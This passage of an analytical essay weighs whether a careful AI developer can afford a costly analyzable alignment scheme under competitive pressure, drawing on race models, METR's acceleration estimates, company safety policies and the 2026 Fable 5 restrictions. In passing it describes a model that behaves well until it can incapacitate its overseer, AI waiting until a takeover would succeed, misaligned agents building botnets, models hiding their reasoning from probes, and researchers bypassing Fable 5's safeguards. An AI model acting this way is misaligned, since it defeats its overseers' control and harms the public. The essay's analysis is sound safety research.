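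People also disagree about how much time safety needs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. That is already longer than seven or nine months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

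A lead may shrink less than expected when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists sheltered behind the leader. These companies train on the answers of American models (distillation), buy training data months later for much less money, and adopt techniques that others have already proven. IFP estimates that distillation alone recovers about half of the 13 months. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

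Delays caused by an analyzable scheme could work similarly against a rival that depends on copying. They would protect less against a rival that is nearly as advanced, because it has less to copy. ChinaTalk also expects the American lead to shrink somewhat if the US limits its companies' computation or their use of AI for research, instead of only delaying releases.

### A race in which caution slows a team down

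Rivals may take more risks when they see a chance to win, rather than moving at the fixed speed assumed so far. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain a lot by choosing less safety when μ is low.

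A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount that depends on μ but not on the number of teams. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in *n* for *n* equally placed teams. With more rivals, the danger therefore counts for less in each team's decision, while the gain stays the same. In equilibrium, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or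 full safety if that exceeds 1.

The following risks of disaster come from the model's formulas with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

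The case in which everyone's capability is known comes closest to Christiano's remark. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its equilibrium safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose to a rival. If the leader were more careful than that, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

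Making analyzable schemes more competitive would have an effect like raising μ, since a team would gain less by leaving them out. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done about μ except to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Christiano's goal for alignment research is similar.

The model fits the objection only partly. The objection concerns a developer that is more careful than its rivals, but the model's teams are all equally worried about disaster and differ only in capability. In the model, a disaster is also no worse than losing to a hated rival.

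A more recent model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute drops that second restriction. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes two players who differ in capability and are unsure whether the prize exists. Losing control of AI can harm them more than winning would benefit them. Depending on these factors, the players may both pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other will not. In a fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the player behind races to catch up.

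In the fourth case, the race ends when the second player comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and reducing that player's supply of chips does not end it. This weakens the idea that a leader can use up its lead on safety work, because its rival may be waiting for it to pause. It also suggests that a persuasive argument about how AI could fail may be worth sharing with rivals, though two-player models are only weak evidence of how governments would react.

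### When insisting lowers the risk

A developer has to weigh the danger of losing its lead against the danger posed by its own system. Let the chance of catastrophe be *c* if a careful developer leads with an analyzable scheme, *u* if it leads with one that nobody can analyze, and *l* if a less careful developer leads. Suppose insisting on the analyzable scheme gives the careful developer a chance *q* of losing the lead.

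If a leading developer insists on an analyzable alignment scheme, the total risk is (1 − *q*)*c* + *ql*. If it doesn't, the risk is *u*. Insisting is safer when *q* is below (*u* − *c*)/(*l* − *c*).

If *c* is 2 percent, *u* is 10 percent and *l* is 20 percent, the threshold is 8/18, so the careful developer should insist unless its chance of losing its lead is above about 44 percent. If its rivals become more careful and *l* falls to 12 percent, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Once rivals are as safe as the careful developer would be with its unanalyzed scheme, insisting can't increase the risk, even if the developer loses its lead.

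The objection is much stronger when rivals are reckless. With *l* at 50 percent, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. It also falls to about 17 percent if analysis adds little safety, with *c* at 8 percent instead of 2 and the other figures at their original values. People who disagree about analyzable schemes may therefore disagree only about how much safer analysis makes a system, and not about the competition.

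The formula for delay helps to estimate *q*. Suppose the careful developer doesn't know its exact lead and thinks any length from zero to 18 months is equally likely. A 10 percent overhead would delay it by about five weeks and give it a 7 percent chance of losing the lead. A twofold overhead would delay it by nine months and raise the chance to 50 percent, which is just over the first threshold of 44 percent and well under the second threshold of 80 percent. At IFP's rate, a twofold overhead would delay it by about three months, and the chance would be only 18 percent. With a 100-fold overhead, the developer would be certain to lose its lead.

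These numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Only the leader's system can cause a catastrophe.
- The careful developer keeps its lead if it doesn't insist. If it had a 20 percent chance of losing it anyway, the original threshold would rise from 44 to about 56 percent.
- A lost lead stays lost, and the careful developer has no influence on whoever takes over.
- The decision doesn't change what rivals do. It might persuade them to adopt the scheme, or it might encourage them to sprint.
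- Avoiding catastrophe is all that matters. The calculation ignores the benefits of AI and who would control it.
- An analyzable scheme exists, and people can put numbers on the risks of all three outcomes.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because builder-breaker review doesn't produce figures such as 2 or 10 percent. Someone who is very unsure of *u* can still use the formula to see which beliefs would change the decision.

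### If one unsafe system is enough

The first assumption may also be badly wrong. Suppose the careful and careless developers both eventually release their systems, and either could cause a catastrophe by itself. Suppose also that the risks are independent and are still 2 percent for the analyzable system, 10 percent for the unanalyzed one and 20 percent for the rival's.

The combined risk is about 22 percent if the careful developer insists on an analyzable scheme and 28 percent if it doesn't, whoever finishes first. Insisting always reduces the risk here, because finishing first doesn't protect anyone. But the reduction is small, and it shrinks as the number of careless developers grows. With five of them, the combined risk is about 68 percent if the careful developer insists and 71 percent if it doesn't. Only measures that bind the careless developers could then make the world reasonably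 safe.

There is still a case for leading if the first developer can use its system to protect everyone else. For example, it might repair vulnerable software before a rival's AI attacks it, or help governments detect dangerous systems. It would need enough time to do this before the rival released its own system. A developer that used most of its lead to develop an analyzable scheme would have less time for defense, although it would have more reason to trust the system it was using.

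How much time is enough depends on what an unsafe system can do. According to The Indian Express, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could create networks of hijacked computers (botnets) that people could not get rid of. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Any developer's agents could launch such an attack, so one careful leader would not prevent it. But people could survive it and respond, which they might not be able to do if a much stronger system took control.

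In the explosive contest that Kokotajlo described, arriving 100 days late is enough to lose. At *g* = 2.5, an overhead of about 29 percent causes that much delay. Even a nine-month delay would matter much less in a contest lasting decades.

### What a month's lead is worth when AI speeds up research

A month's lead is worth more when AI improves faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

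METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

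When research moves twice as fast, a seven-month lead contains as much progress as 14 months did before, so the lead is more valuable and losing it is more dangerous. The speedup doesn't affect every source of delay in the same way. Needing twice as much computation still sets the developer back by the same amount of progress. If faster research helps analyzable and ordinary systems equally, the developer can make up that progress in about four and a half months instead of nine. But a rival that speeds up equally can also close its gap in half the time, so the delay stays roughly the same relative to the lead.

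Steps that take a fixed amount of human time set a developer back further as AI speeds up development. Suppose outside experts need three months to look for holes in a scheme's safety argument. A developer that waits for them used to give up three months of progress and now gives up six. Analyzable schemes are especially affected because people have to do much of the analysis. The setback is smaller if AI speeds up the analysis too. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and judging whether a story of failure is plausible is not one of them.

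An initial delay of nine months could also keep growing if the developer's own AI does the research. If the developer lets only analyzable systems work on their successors, and those systems are weaker or slower, each new generation arrives later than it otherwise would have. The developer could avoid this by using ordinary models for research and applying the scheme only to systems it deploys, but it would then be trusting unanalyzed AI with its most sensitive work.

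METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. A conversion based only on chips therefore leaves out an increasingly important part of progress. METR also found no clear bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away.

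*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions in its introduction that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. If that happened, a developer that was three months behind could face a rival several years ahead in capability. Even the five-week delay that a 10 percent overhead causes today might then be too long, unless automated research shrank the overhead as quickly.

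## What developers and governments have done when safety was costly

Frontier developers have had several years to show how much they will give up for safety. In December 2022, Christiano discussed what to expect from them with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

Christiano predicted that alignment would take 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If they looked significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI by 3 to 6 months. In a typical scenario that goes badly, he expected a delay of one to two years, and thought institutional, political and social obstacles would make a longer delay hard to achieve. Alfour put the investment at 1 to 5 percent, and warned that it would be hard to tell alignment work from money spent to save face after a small accident. Alfour agreed about the delay, largely because OpenAI, Anthropic and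 DeepMind were at the forefront and concerned about the risks.

These forecasts suggest roughly how much overhead developers could accept from an alignment scheme. A developer that devotes half its resources to alignment can accept ARC's conjectured alignment tax of 100 percent, while one that devotes 5 percent can accept an overhead of about 5 percent. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a delay of 3 to 6 months makes up for an overhead of about 26 to 58 percent, and a two-year delay makes up for a roughly sixfold increase in computation. The 100-fold overhead of weight-sparse models exceeds what even Christiano's highest figures would allow.

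The forecasts of investment are hard to check because companies rarely report how much they spend on alignment. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time on a related task, searching for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for almost any request. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do that in seven hours. The search was meant to prevent misuse, which is a different problem from aligning the model.

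### Delays that companies chose

Two of the longest release delays ended in March 2023. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. The company said in its 2023 statement on safety that it had prioritized using Claude for safety research, and had begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer and better aligned before releasing it.

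Both delays were at least as long as the 3 to 6 months Christiano forecast. But some of the work also made the models more useful, and both companies started waiting before ChatGPT showed how much demand there was for chatbots. The forecast was about AI progress in general, which holding back one model doesn't necessarily slow.

Since then, companies have more often limited who can use a model, usually because people might misuse it. Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit flaws in software, so the company shared it only with selected partners, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Anthropic later publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards.

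Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public on September 30, 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It chose to give the US government access first and collect feedback from testers before a wider release, according to a Slovenian news report, *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. Two weeks later, Google described its approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

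A limited release reduces a developer's sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, so the developer loses little of its lead. An analyzable alignment scheme that made the model weaker would slow that research too. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach is closer to this second case, because it delayed the development of models as well as their sale.

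Christiano expected longer delays only after more alarming evidence, such as a test suggesting that an AI coup had a real chance of success. Another example was an experiment in which a model behaved well until it was smart enough to incapacitate its overseer, and then did so on its first attempt. He thought such evidence would be enough to make the leading companies delay longer. Alfour expected people to dismiss experiments because the deployed system would still look safe, and expected a real system to wait until it was likely to succeed.

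The Hugging Face breach happened on another company's real systems, so nobody could dismiss it as a laboratory result. But it wasn't an attempt to take control from people, so it doesn't settle this disagreement, and the forecast of one to two years remains untested.

### What company policies say about careless rivals

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 version as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

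Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February of that year, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is essentially the objection to insisting on analyzable schemes, applied to safety measures in general. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so it dropped its earlier commitment before keeping it had caused the company to fall behind.

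Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post about the change. It had hoped that when a model crossed a preset capability threshold, this would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also found that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

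The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

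A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is automating research.

Neither commitment covers the case the objection raises, in which a careless rival is close behind. With OpenAI and Google both near the frontier, Anthropic seems unlikely to have clear evidence that it is alone. In all other cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer.

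Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans.

In its new policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make a strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. An analyzable alignment scheme could provide such an argument, but developers don't have to explain how the training procedure makes the model safe. They can instead use evidence that a model is too weak to do serious harm unnoticed, or rely on monitoring and tests of its behavior.

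In the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

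In an earlier update, Google DeepMind (2025) gave a similar reason for not acting alone, calling security a "collective-action problem" because one developer's precautions do much less good if others don't take them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company consider rivals' models when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk.

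Taking rivals' models into account is reasonable for misuse, because someone who can already get instructions for a weapon from one model gains little from a second. But a second unaligned system could cause a catastrophe of its own. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' models among the considerations for misuse, but not among those for deploying models that could automate AI research or work against their developers. It requires precautions before Google releases such models publicly or uses them internally in risky ways, but Google can continue developing them without those precautions.

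OpenAI's clause does not distinguish misuse from misalignment. But if OpenAI applied its conditions strictly, it could rarely relax its alignment requirements, because releasing another unaligned system would usually increase the overall risk.

### The June 2026 withdrawal and the GPT-5.6 preview

The US government has shown that it can restrict access to a company's models within hours. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as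 little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had tried to block. Anthropic replied that other deployed models could already perform these tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Google uses this argument about misuse in its framework, but the argument didn't stop the government from acting.

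On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke the agreement or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

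OpenAI also limited a release that month, at the government's request. It first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners the government had approved. There were 20 of them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release soon. It released the model to the public 13 days later, on July 9, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

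Within a month, the government had restricted the newest models of two leading American developers without a new law. This weakens the objection's premise that nobody will handicap other developers in time, at least for developers in the United States. But the two restrictions differed in content and duration, and neither applied to developers in China.

The process was also a poor model for a safety standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary because it did not rest on formal testing or agreed thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it, and considers the framework voluntary in name only. In October it was still unclear which models the framework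 covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Developers can't design a scheme to meet an unpublished standard, and other countries can't easily adopt one. The Atlantic Council adds that a later administration could undo executive measures as easily as this one made them, and it wants Congress to pass a law.

These events show little about whether governments would make developers adopt an analyzable scheme. Officials worried that people would use the models for cyberattacks, and they lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after discussing safeguards with Anthropic. The Commerce Department's letter did not require Anthropic to change how it trains its models or explain why they are aligned. Both restrictions were very short and applied to models the companies had already built. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, 19 days of growth would offset an overhead of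 only about 5 percent.

### What researchers choose to study

An analyzable scheme also depends on research that may take years to produce anything useful. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to what it called a pragmatic approach. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure its progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first, even if they explained little about the network.

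Disappointing results had contributed to the change. Earlier that year, the team had tested sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can often name. The autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are much simpler detectors that researchers train directly on the network's activity.

Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the more ambitious aim the same month, arguing that researchers were making real progress towards circuits that were simpler and more faithful to how the models work. People who understand why a method works are also better able to predict when it will fail.

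The two sides differ mainly over which kind of progress to trust. A probe that detects harmful requests is useful immediately, and researchers can measure its accuracy. But high accuracy on today's models doesn't show that the probe will work on a model that has learned to hide what it is doing. A full explanation of the model might show that, but only if researchers finish it in time, and they may spend years making circuits smaller without learning anything that makes a frontier model safer.

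Google DeepMind's decision is weak evidence about what companies will sacrifice, because a small research team costs little and does not make the company's models less capable. The team changed its approach because it doubted that full reverse engineering would be worth the effort, and the same researchers might still welcome a working scheme. But such a scheme is less likely to arrive soon if fewer people work on it. ARIA's decision to drop the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI program had a similar effect.

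Anthropic plans to include interpretability in its regular assessments of Claude's alignment, alongside tests in which people or AI systems try to provoke bad behavior. Interpretability can provide evidence about a model even if nobody can explain the whole network.

### Moderate costs and very large ones

Developers have accepted moderate costs that no law required. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, which it called ASL-3. They include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it could do this alone "at reasonable costs". Some other companies introduced similar classifiers, which reduced any competitive disadvantage.

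An analyzable scheme with an overhead of a few percent might spread in the same way, but developers would still need a reason to want it. Developers can already test for the danger that classifiers address, while an analyzable scheme mainly protects against failures that may not appear until systems are much more capable.

A twofold overhead, with its delay of about nine months, would be much harder to accept. Anthropic waited about that long to release Claude in 2022 and 2023, but it had a working model for its own research throughout. Its policy has since moved away from accepting such a delay on its own. A careful developer might still accept the overhead if it had a long lead or if its rivals accepted it too.

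The only evidence about very expensive safety measures is statements of intent. Anthropic has written that some measures in its earlier policy might be "outright impossible" without collective action. Its example is a security standard for protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. The research organization RAND has said that nobody can currently meet this standard and that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. The example concerns theft, and an alignment scheme could be very expensive without needing a government's help. But a company that won't promise to pay for strong security on its own is also unlikely to accept a 100-fold overhead on its own.

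No developer has had to choose whether to adopt an analyzable scheme for a frontier model, because nobody has one at any level of overhead. A company might act differently if it had a working scheme and clear evidence that its ordinary systems were about to fail. It could also ask the government to impose binding rules on its rivals, as many employees of AI companies already have. But a 100-fold overhead would cause a five-year delay, and Christiano expected further delay to become difficult after one to two years, even in a situation that looked dangerous.
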